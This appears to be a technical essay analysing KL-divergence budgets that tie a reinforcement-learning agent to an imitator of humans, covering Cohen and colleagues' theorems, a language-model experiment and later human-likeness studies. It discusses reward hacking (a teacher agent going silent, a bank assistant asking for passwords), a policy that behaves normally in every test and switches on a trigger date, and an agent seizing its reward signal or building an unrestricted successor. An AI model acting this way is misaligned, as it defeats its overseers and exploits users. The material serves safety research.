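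Tightening the bound enough to protect against rare events is impractical. Bounding the total variation by 0.01 through Pinsker's inequality already requires a divergence of at most 0.00005 nats in each of the two steps. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster doesn't exceed two in a million, the total variation would have to be at most 0.000001, and the divergence in each step at most 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats.

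Total variation is more useful for averages of bounded quantities. Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013) show in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* that the average of any payoff can change by at most the total variation distance times the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. (Their distance runs from 0 to 2, so their formula has an extra factor of one half.) Suppose a bad reply can cost the bank at most $100. Then a distance of 0.01 from the staff adds at most $1 to the average cost of a reply, which the bank might accept. If a stolen password can cost $1 million, the same distance could add up to $10,000 to the average.

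### Total variation as a constraint on the optimizer

So far the developer has limited KL(π‖β) during training and used total variation only afterwards to analyze the result. The developer could instead limit TV(π,β) directly. The triangle inequality would then apply without converting the gap between π and β, and if the imitator were perfect, the policy's total variation distance from the humans would be at most the chosen limit.

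Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be a bad choice, even with a perfect imitator. Their Theorem 2 concerns the policy with the highest expected reward within a given total variation distance of β. If this policy gives an action more probability than β does, the action is reward-optimal, meaning no other action at that point leads to higher expected reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy gives an action a that is not reward-optimal more probability than β does. Moving a small amount of probability from a to a reward-optimal action brings the policy closer to β at a by that amount, and moves it away at the other action by at most the same amount, so the new policy is still within the limit. It also earns more reward, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best one allowed.

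Charalambous and colleagues solved the general version of this problem in closed form. The distribution with the highest expected payoff within a total variation limit shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the outcomes with the highest payoff, taking it from those with the lowest payoff first and leaving the other probabilities unchanged.

The table below shows this for the bank, with four kinds of reply and an imitator that matches the staff perfectly. The last column uses the earlier closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ = 0.5.

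| Kind of reply | Reward | Staff and imitator | Best policy with TV(π,β) ≤ 0.1 | Best policy with a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the password | 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Solves the problem | 0.7 | 60% | 60% | 75.5% |
| Partly solves it | 0.4 | 30% | 30% | 20.7% |
| Refers the customer elsewhere | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Average reward | | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The total variation limit produces an assistant that asks for passwords in one reply out of ten, though neither the staff nor the imitator ever does, and that solves no more problems legitimately than before. Under the KL penalty, the assistant earns almost as much reward by giving good replies more often, at a divergence of 0.06 nats. The KL penalty can't introduce password requests when β gives them zero probability, which is why Cohen and colleagues prefer KL.

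Cohen and colleagues have in mind the case where the very highest rewards come from exploiting the reward's flaws. By Theorem 2, a policy optimized under a total variation limit then puts all its added probability on the exploits. If the reward were right, the developer would want reward-optimal actions, but would also have no need to hold the policy near the imitator.

A smaller limit reduces the damage, since the policy can add no more probability to password requests than the limit, but it reduces the benefit in the same proportion. The formula of Charalambous and colleagues caps the gain in average reward at the limit times the range of rewards. With a limit of one in a million, the assistant would be about as safe as the imitator but would have learned almost nothing from reinforcement learning.

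KL's advantage is less clear-cut for real language models, which give almost every reply some positive probability. KL penalizes unlikely replies heavily but doesn't rule them out. Raising an event's probability from 50% to 60% requires a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, while raising it from one in a million to 10% requires 1.06 nats. Both changes require a total variation of about 0.1. A generous KL limit still allows the second change, so preferring KL to total variation doesn't make a 10-nat limit safe.

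Some developers do constrain total variation during reinforcement learning, for a different purpose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, stops rewarding changes to a sampled token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) both describe this ratio as a noisy single-sample estimate of the total variation between the new policy and the one that generated the data. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a direct estimate of a divergence such as total variation, and report faster and more stable training.

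Their examples show that the right measure depends on the purpose. When a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks further increases. A fall from 0.99 to 0.8 moves far more probability, but a typical range allows its ratio of 0.81. Qi and colleagues consider the first change nearly harmless to stable training and the second risky, and they add that low-probability tokens are important for exploration. A bank worried about password requests would want to prevent the first change, because it makes something rare a hundred times more likely.

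Their theory uses total variation because rewards are bounded and a small distance therefore limits the error in an update's estimated improvement. The theory limits only the distance from the policy that generated the latest data, so a hundred updates that each move the policy by 0.01 can add up to a distance of 1.

For chaining the two gaps, total variation is therefore more useful for analysis than as a constraint. A developer who wants a total variation guarantee can get one by constraining KL, since a KL budget of 0.02 nats implies TV(π,β) ≤ 0.1. But constraining total variation doesn't bound KL. The password-requesting policy in the table satisfies TV(π,β) ≤ 0.1, yet its KL divergence from the imitator is infinite.

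## A KL budget on a Bayesian imitator

A KL budget rules out a reply only when the imitator gives that reply probability zero. An imitator that learns by Bayes' rule rarely does. It starts with many hypotheses about how people behave, each with a prior weight. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, so a reply gets positive probability if even one hypothesis with nonzero weight gives it positive probability.

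### An imitator that counts

Laplace's rule is the simplest example. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses among k actions. After n observations, of which nᵢ were action i, the rule predicts action i with probability (nᵢ + 1)/(n + k). *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) notes that this is the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior over distributions on the k actions.

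Suppose there are ten possible kinds of reply to a certain question from the bank's customers. The staff always use the same one, and one of the other nine asks for a password. After n observations, the imitator gives the usual reply probability (n + 1)/(n + k) and each of the others 1/(n + k). Its imitation error is

ε = KL(τ‖β) = ln( (n + k)/(n + 1) ) ≈ (k − 1)/n.

A policy that always asks for the password has

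KL(π‖β) = ln(n + k).

With k = 10, the two quantities are:

| Observations n | Imitation error, nats | Cost of always asking for the password, nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 4.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.00090 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000090 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000000090 | 20.7 |

The error is inversely proportional to the number of observations, while the KL divergence needed to abandon human behaviour grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 observations to a million cuts the error by a factor of about 9,500 but doesn't quite triple the divergence needed. The developer would need about 485 million observations of this one question for a budget of 20 nats to rule out a complete switch. A budget too small for a complete switch still allows a partial one. At a million observations, 10 nats is enough for the policy to ask for the password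 76% of the time.

No policy's KL divergence from the imitator can exceed ln(n + k) at a single choice, because the imitator gives every action a probability of at least 1/(n + k). *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) uses the same bound to analyze the rule.

A better counting rule would not help much. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* gives an upper limit on the expected error of Laplace's rule for any human distribution, ln(1 + (k − 1)/(n + 1)), and the expected error for the bank's staff equals that limit. So the rule learns quickly even in its worst case. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) describes a common variant, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which adds 1/2 to each count instead of 1. At a million observations, this halves the bank's imitation error and raises the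 KL divergence needed to switch from 13.8 to 14.5 nats. Adding a far smaller number would raise that divergence further, but the imitator would then have a larger log loss whenever a member of staff did something for the first time.

With two actions, Laplace's rule reproduces the worst case from the previous section. If b = ln(n + 2), then e^(−ε) = (n + 1)/(n + 2) and e^(−b) = 1/(n + 2). These sum to 1, so the budget is just large enough for a policy that never does what the staff do.

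Now suppose the question is new, so n = 0. The imitator gives every reply probability 1/k, so a complete switch uses ln k nats of the KL budget, or 2.3 nats for ten replies, however much data the imitator has on other questions. The imitator in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* keeps separate counts for each state and predicts a fixed distribution p in any state that the demonstrations never reached, so it works this way when p is uniform.

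Novelty makes an even larger difference when the policy acts repeatedly. Suppose the imitator keeps updating its counts during a conversation, including on the policy's own actions. Each password request then makes the next one more probable. In a new context, a hundred requests in a row add 29 nats to the KL divergence, and the last adds only 0.09. If the imitator has already seen staff answer the question a million times, the same hundred requests add 1,018 nats.

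### Theorem 1: human until something new happens

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result in their Theorem 1 for an imitator that can use any pattern a computer program can express. The switch's small KL divergence therefore doesn't seem to depend on the imitator keeping separate counts, which can't carry a pattern over from one context to another.

This imitator is Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs that output probabilities for the next symbol given the symbols so far. A program ℓ bits long gets prior weight 2^(−ℓ). Some programs never finish computing, so their probabilities can sum to less than 1. The symbols are alternating actions and observations. Humans chose the actions in the first part of the history, and β is the mixture's prediction of what comes next.

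The Kolmogorov complexity K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function or number, or that recognizes a given event. An event is a set of histories, such as all those in which the latest message has a date in 2030 or later. An event is unprecedented if it has not happened before. The proof of Theorem 1 constructs a policy that maximizes a utility function U after an unprecedented event, and shows that this policy is close to β.

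1. Choose an event E that has not happened yet and that a short program can recognize.
2. Write a planner, which searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds a target v. It evaluates policies in the mixture's own model of the environment. Any v below the best achievable value will do.
3. Take any program ν that predicts the history. Build a modified program ν′ that runs ν until E happens and runs the planner from then on. It is longer than ν by at most Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d. Here p is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant.
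4. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
5. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions. The data multiply both weights by the same factor, so their ratio is unchanged when E happens.
6. Do this for every ν. The posterior weights of all programs sum to 1, so those of the modified programs sum to at least 2^(−Δ).
7. After E, all the modified programs act as the planner does. If π is the planner's policy, then β(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a) for every sequence of actions a, whatever the observations.
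8. The log-ratio ln(π(a)/β(a)) is therefore never more than Δ · ln 2, and neither is its average under π:

KL(π‖β) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats.

The 2024 preprint states the theorem with Δ/log 2 on the right-hand side. With natural logarithms that is 1.44Δ nats, whereas a weight of 2^(−Δ) gives 0.69Δ. The printed inequality is still true, but its bound is about twice the one the proof gives. If Δ is 100 bits, the planner's divergence is at most 69 nats. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is in bits and the factor is 1 either way.

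Step 7 limits the largest ratio of π to β, so the planner would also satisfy a density cap of 2^Δ.

The same inequality explains why Solomonoff induction is a good imitator. If some program computes the human distribution τ and has weight w, then β(a) ≥ w · τ(a), so the imitation error is at most ln(1/w). Data that favour τ raise w towards 1 and push the error towards zero. But the mixture also stays close to every other simple continuation of the history. Giving planners 2^(−100) of the weight adds only about 10⁻³⁰ nats to the imitation error, yet KL(π‖τ) is infinite if π acts as a planner would and humans never would.

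Theorem 1 shows that some policy within the budget achieves more than v, so the best policy within the budget does too. Whether that is dangerous depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues consider a real-world agent whose utility is the sum of its rewards. They suppose that the only way to secure near-maximal reward permanently is to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering. They call this setting fairly plausible and cite other work in support, but the theorem doesn't prove that it holds.

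The agent can also save its KL budget for later, because KL divergence over a whole history is the divergence up to some time plus the expected divergence afterwards. If nothing requires urgent action, a policy can copy the imitator exactly until E happens, which uses none of the budget, and then use all of it to change its behavior. The bank's assistant could behave like the imitator in every test before 2030 and start asking for passwords on 1 January 2030.

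### What the bound adds up to

K(U) is small if utility is the sum of rewards, because a program for adding numbers is short. K(E) depends on which new event occurs, and a date or a round number takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues describe d as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

The term K(v·p) is the number of bits needed to specify the threshold at which the planner stops searching. The planner can't compute the mixture's expected utility directly, because that requires dividing by p, which it can only approximate from below. Instead, it searches until expected utility times p exceeds the threshold, which is written into its program. The threshold has to be v·p, and if it is set too high, the search never stops. Since v can be any value below the optimum, one can choose it to make v·p simple, but this gives up some utility.

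This term is roughly 50 bits, or 35 nats, for a history that contains about a billion bits of surprise for the mixture. If the history contains J bits of surprise, p is about 2^(−J). The exponent and about ten more binary digits specify v·p closely enough for v to be within 0.1% of the optimum. An exponent of a billion takes about 40 bits, and the other digits take about ten. Cohen and colleagues add that any simple pattern in how well the mixture predicts would shorten the description.

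These estimates show that the theorem can't determine whether a small budget is safe. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a Δ of 14.4 bits, and 20 nats to 28.9 bits, which is less than four bytes and too short for a planner in an ordinary programming language. If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats. In a language designed to make the planner a single short instruction, Δ could be small, but d would then reflect the choice of language more than the imitation.

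However, the theorem concerns a budget for the agent's whole lifetime. An agent that may diverge by 0.01 nats per token over a million tokens has a total budget of 10,000 nats. It could switch to the planner and follow it from then on while using less than 693 nats in total, however long it continues. The result is therefore a serious objection to giving long-lived agents budgets that look small per token.

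### Why more data barely helps

The bound does not depend on the amount of human data. A million staff replies from before 2030 fit the hypothesis that staff always behave in a certain way no better than the hypothesis that they behave that way until 2030 and maximize reward afterwards. The second hypothesis starts with a lower weight because its program is longer, but replies from before 2030 cannot lower its weight any further relative to the first.

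More data can still raise the bound in two ways. A longer history can increase K(v·p), but only about as fast as the logarithm of J. It also leaves fewer simple events that can separate ν from ν′, since an event that has already happened no longer does. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month.

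Their Proposition 2 bounds how fast the remaining events become complicated. As t grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event that will occur after time t grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below log t and even log log t.

The proof uses only events of the form "the history has reached length T", whose complexity is K(T) plus a constant. Cohen and colleagues then cite a 1970 theorem of Zvonkin and Levin. It says that if f is a computable function that never decreases and grows without limit, then for every large enough t there is a later time T with K(T) below f(t). To prove this, let j be f(t) rounded down, and let T be the first time at which f reaches j + 1, which is later than t. A program can find T from f and j, so K(T) is at most K(j) plus a constant. K(j) grows only about as fast as log j, so for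 large j this bound is below j, and therefore below f(t).

The proposition doesn't limit how far away the event is, and an event in a trillion years wouldn't matter to the bank. But there is always a fairly simple event nearby, because the next power of two arrives before the history doubles in length. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, and describing the exponent 20 takes about 8.6 bits, plus a constant. After a trillion steps, it is 2⁴⁰, whose exponent takes about 10.2 bits, plus the same constant. A millionfold increase in experience adds only 1.6 bits, or 1.1 nats, to this part of the bound. Under Laplace's rule in a familiar context, the same increase would add 13.8 nats.

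Reaching a round number of time steps is an artificial reason to expect people to change. Cohen and colleagues offer a practical analogy from self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

### From Solomonoff induction to trained networks

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues show that computable approximations converge to it, but their theorem applies in the limit of unlimited computation. They call this the main limitation of their negative results. They respond that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make developers wary of increasingly careful learning systems. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who argues that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

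That answer supports a general preference for simplicity, but the proof also needs the imitator to give enough weight to the modified programs. These contain a planner that may search for an astronomically long time, while a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If the prior penalized running time as well as length, say by one bit for each doubling of the running time, a planner that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps would add 69 nats to the penalty. A trained network might give such a planner much less weight than Solomonoff induction does.

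The network doesn't need to contain a planner, because the optimized policy can do the searching. The imitator only has to give the resulting behaviour enough probability. An ordinary language model may well do that if the behaviour is simple, such as sending the same message every time.

This makes it important whether high-reward behaviour is simple in practice. Cohen and colleagues break their argument into four claims:

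- A Bayesian imitator must give some credence to actions that the demonstrator would never take.
- Reinforcement learning can exploit that credence.
- Nearly reward-maximizing policies have short descriptions.
- The imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in novel situations.

In the theory, the claim about short descriptions is true almost by definition, since "do whatever maximizes U" is short however complicated the resulting actions are. For real models it is an empirical question, and the authors say their language-model experiment did not verify it. In that experiment, the trained policy settled on simple behaviour that was probably optimal, but its optimality was not the reason it was simple.

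Suppose an imitator of amateur chess players gives each winning move a probability of 10%. A policy that wins in forty moves then has a KL divergence of 40 · ln 10 = 92 nats from the imitator, and a second game adds another 92. If the imitator were Solomonoff induction, the description of a chess engine would add to the divergence only once, and further games would add almost nothing. A real language model is probably somewhere in between, since it can assign higher probability to strong moves after seeing a few of them.

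Separately, Theorem 1 shows only that a policy exists, and training would have to find it. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that modern reinforcement learning methods limit how much each update changes the probabilities of actions, so a model generally won't adopt a very unexpected strategy unless similar ones have already worked. A behaviour that uses 13.8 nats of the KL budget appears in about one in a million of the imitator's samples, which a large training run might encounter. At 69 nats, the rate falls to about one in 10³⁰, and no training run would find the behaviour by sampling from the imitator. Training could still reach it gradually if each intermediate step earned more reward. A commenter on the post suggests that the KL term mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model can exploit its reward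 in well-written prose.

Another objection, raised by a reader in an online discussion of the paper, is that imitation isn't obviously more limited than learning from reward. The reader argued that if a situation is familiar enough for an agent to extrapolate from past rewards to future ones, an imitator can probably extrapolate from past normal behaviour too. Someone else replied that reward may extrapolate further, because people can confidently reward a win at chess or a cure for malaria even when they wouldn't have taken any of the same steps themselves.

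The objection is reasonable as a claim about predictions, but a KL budget prevents abnormal behaviour only if the imitator is also extremely confident about what people won't do. Suppose the imitator gives normal behaviour a probability of 99.9999% in a new situation. A policy can still move entirely to the remaining one in a million with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. For the move to require 100 nats, the imitator would have to give that behaviour a probability below 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

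### Using the same weights for caution

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers who want a reference for a goal-directed agent should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation. They propose instead using an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) that underestimates the probability of each action and asks for help.

A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the KL budget but keeps the universal prior, a mixture over programs that the agent uses to plan. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can do.

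The safety proof resembles that of Theorem 1, except in what the modified programs predict after E. For each program that fits the history, there is a slightly longer one that agrees with it until E happens and then predicts a reward of −L forever. If these programs have a combined weight of w when E happens, the predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1) · w. If L + 1 is at least 2/w, this value is at most −1, and the mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough relative to the complexity of E, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor has.

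The same weight that kept the KL divergence of a switch small in Theorem 1 now makes the agent avoid novelty. If the mentors are short programs, the agent never takes an action that every mentor would give probability zero. This guarantee is relative to the mentors and doesn't require chaining two divergences.

The required L grows exponentially with the complexity of the event. If w is 2^(−100), L must be about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The condition that mentors be short programs is also hard to meet with human mentors, because a program that recognizes "no human would do this" may have to contain a detailed model of humans. Ebtekar and Cohen prove an upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety, but the limit is proportional to L, so at 10³⁰ it exceeds any real lifetime. The true number of deferrals could be much smaller, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether a useful setting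 exists.

They do prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) has a related result for a different setting. Any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe there while querying a mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps also has an average reward shortfall that goes to zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several remaining problems. Their agent is not computable either, though they cite work suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction, which might make a practical version feasible. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it will also avoid good outcomes that require abilities no mentor has. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

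## A language model given 10 and 20 nats to spend

Theorem 1 concerns an imitator that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a KL budget on a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

### The teacher and the student

In the experiment, the agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and Mixtral writes the student's. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small classifier scores its sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), which is the agent's reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens, and the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards. Nobody would want a teacher who maximized this score, although good teaching probably does make students sound happier.

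Mixtral is also the imitator β, so the agent's KL divergence compares its probabilities for the teacher's next token with Mixtral's.

The agent is a single trained layer that takes Mixtral's internal activations as input. For each token, the layer outputs adjustments to Mixtral's probabilities and the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on that token. The software then mixes the adjusted distribution with Mixtral's own in the proportion that gives the chosen divergence. After the agent picks a token, the software subtracts ln(π/β) for that token from the remaining budget, so the agent can use its budget early or save it for later. Training ran for 6 million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million.

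Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the question is what a well-optimized policy does under a budget, but its low reward shows that training didn't reliably find the best strategy at 10 nats.

### What the agents learned

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's lines are empty, the student's replies tend to be empty too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. A cheerful reply would earn more, but empty exchanges take so few tokens that many more of them fit. For example, if 200 tokens remain after the opening and an ordinary exchange takes 40, there is room for 5 exchanges, which earn at most 5 in total. If an empty exchange takes 8 tokens, there is room for 25, which earn 12.5.

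The first few empty replies account for a large share of the KL divergence that the agents accumulate by staying silent. Once the transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds little KL divergence. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 also accumulates KL divergence when it switches and almost none afterwards.

With 20 nats, the agent can make empty replies the norm. It also switches from double to single spacing between lines, which fits more exchanges into the episode and, again, adds to the divergence basically only once. With 10 nats, it can't change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it uses almost all of the 10 nats to make them more likely, with moderate success.

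Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first agent named in each column, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | 20 nats against Mixtral | 10 nats against Mixtral | 20 nats against 10 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 17.7% ± 4.3 |
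| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% ± 2.2 | 29.0% ± 5.1 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

The intervals are as wide as 300 independent comparisons would give, so they reflect the sampling of transcripts but not the differences between training runs. Only three runs remained at each budget. The judge is a fairly weak model by 2026 standards, though it's hard to imagine a better judge preferring the silent teacher. More importantly for chaining, the comparison is with Mixtral, not human teachers.

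The agents also trained on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which left less per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and were more frequent with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. These agents had 3 million extra training steps, which may explain some of the increase. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total KL divergence, not divergence per token.

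Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure in Theorem 1 precisely. The experiment also leaves open whether optimal policies tend to be simple, and it covers only one task and one base model, from 2023. It does show that 10 or 20 nats are enough to move a real imitator into a simple pattern that it would rarely produce by itself.

### Is the agent more than 10 nats from humans?

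Chaining also involves a third distribution, τ, the process that generated Mixtral's training data. Cohen and colleagues guess at the agent's divergence from it. Ten nats corresponds to a probability ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from τ, even though it is at most 10 nats from Mixtral.

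The inference is valid for an agent that is always silent. Let A be the event that the teacher is repeatedly silent. If π(A) = 1, then KL(π‖τ) is at least ln(1/τ(A)), which exceeds 10 when τ(A) is below one in 22,026. But the 10-nat agent succeeds only some of the time, which weakens the bound. To show a divergence above 10 nats, τ(A) would have to be below one in 96,000 if π(A) is 90%, and below one in 1.9 billion if π(A) is 50%. For the 20-nat agent, showing a divergence above 20 nats would require a human rate below one in 485 million even if the agent were always silent. Few people can reliably guess rates this low. The agent's other departures from human behaviour would add to the divergence, so the conclusion may well be true, but the 1-in-22,000 guess doesn't establish it.

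It's also unclear which humans τ describes. Mixtral was trained on documents, some of which contain blank templates or dialogues with missing lines. If these are the source of the silent pattern, Mixtral may be estimating its training data correctly, and the gap is between that data and the behavior of real teachers.

One could measure the human rate directly by asking people to play the teacher, with the same opening and the same Mixtral student. If none of 66,000 conversations contained repeated silence, the rate would be below one in 22,026 with 95% confidence. That limit and the agent's rate of silence, which is easy to measure, would together give a lower bound on KL(π‖τ). Such an experiment could prove that an agent is far from humans, but proving that it is close would be much harder, since a coarse count can miss differences within each category.

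### Later tests on held-out human text

Cohen and colleagues report no test of their agents on human-written replies. Such a test is cheap, and the unknown entropy H(τ) cancels when one subtracts the imitator's average log loss on those replies from the policy's:

loss of π − loss of β = KL(τ‖π) − KL(τ‖β).

This difference measures how much human behaviour the policy has stopped producing, and it would clearly show a switch to silence. If a policy is silent 99% of the time and otherwise copies the imitator, its loss on a non-silent reply is higher than the imitator's by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But like the imitation loss, the difference would hardly change if the bank's assistant added password requests to a few of its replies.

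Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) report the closest later experiment with a language model in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model to write the next line of everyday conversations. A second copy of the model compared each line with what the person wrote and gave a reward of up to 2, for similar meaning and for including the same information. Training also included a KL penalty with a small coefficient, 0.001.

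The reward rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The mean log-probability of the real human lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with reasoning. Ordinary imitation training on the same conversations raised this log-probability to −1.72. In blind comparisons with the real lines, annotators preferred the original model's lines 36.5% of the time and never preferred lines from the models trained on the judge's reward.

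So optimizing a reward for resembling humans made the model worse at predicting them. This doesn't quite test chaining, because Gandhi and colleagues don't report the final KL divergence from the starting model, which could be large with such a small coefficient, and the starting model was already a chat assistant rather than a plain imitator.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares released models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Each model scored human messages from five collections of conversations. The paper reports perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The table gives the results for Reddit comments. The fourth column converts the change in perplexity to nats, and the last gives a similarity score called MAUVE.

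| Model family | Base model's perplexity | Post-trained model's perplexity | Rise in loss, nats per token | MAUVE, base → post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 0.23 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 0.56 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 0.91 | 0.97 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 1.87 | 0.96 → 0.78 |

An increase of 0.91 nats per token raises the loss on a 30-token comment by 27 nats. Some of the rise may come from the prompts, because the base models simply continued the conversation while the post-trained models received instructions to imitate the user. The developers' post-training also included more than reinforcement learning, so the figures don't isolate the effect of optimizing a reward.

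MAUVE compares samples of human and model text, so in principle it also detects behaviour that a model adds. It groups the texts into clusters by meaning and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. A score of 1 means that the sets look the same. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a different measure, finds that MAUVE depends on the number of samples and clusters, and that with the usual one cluster per ten samples it is still unstable at 5,000 samples. Kang and colleagues used roughly that ratio with about 1,000 samples for Reddit, which is too few for any sample-based score to reliably detect something that happens once in 22,000 replies.

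In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models predicted these choices worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the effect grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but they held across prompt formats, which makes prompting a less likely explanation. The post-trained models were also less accurate at picking the most likely human response, so their greater predictability doesn't fully explain the effect.

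Further training doesn't always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on human choices, and it predicted people better than its base model on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. A model can also improve on some kinds of text while getting worse on average. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which two models differ, reports that the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model rose by more than 4 after chat training, but the chat version was better on 17 of the 26 kinds of text the method identified.

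### Policies anchored to human players and drivers

Researchers outside language modelling have run experiments closer to the full chain, with an imitator of humans, a policy optimized near it, and a test on human data that neither had seen. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained an imitator on more than 100,000 two-player human games, then improved it by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They tested how well the resulting agents played with the imitator, and compared how well the agents and the imitator predicted human moves in held-out games. They report that the agents played better than the imitator and remained human-like.

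In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by having them practise with copies of themselves. They tested the drivers in 10,000 held-out scenarios among vehicles that replayed recorded human trajectories. A driver trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding a KL penalty towards an imitator trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate to 0.7%, but increased the rate of leaving the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. An imitation-only model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios.

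This is good evidence that an imperfect imitator can make an optimized policy more compatible with people. But the driving reward already penalized collisions, whereas the bank's reward favours password requests. The Hanabi and driving penalties also both use KL(β‖π), which mainly discourages the policy from dropping the imitator's behaviours and does less to discourage it from adding new ones. *SPACeR* (2025), another method for training simulated drivers, uses KL(π‖β), the order that Cohen and colleagues studied.

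### Where the human distribution is countable

The missing comparison is much easier to make for multiple-choice questions, because they have few possible answers and many people have answered them. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets of such questions to measure the total variation distance between human answers and the predictions of 45 models. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. The best model scored 40.8.

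Their results partly contradict the other comparisons. Large instruction-tuned models did better overall than their base versions, though instruction tuning hurt on questions where people disagree. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 27.6 overall with instruction tuning and 13.3 without it. However, Hu and colleagues gave the two kinds of model different tasks. They read the base models' probabilities for each answer directly, but asked the instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. A model can forecast human answers well and still answer differently itself. The bank's assistant might ask for a password even after correctly stating that staff never do.

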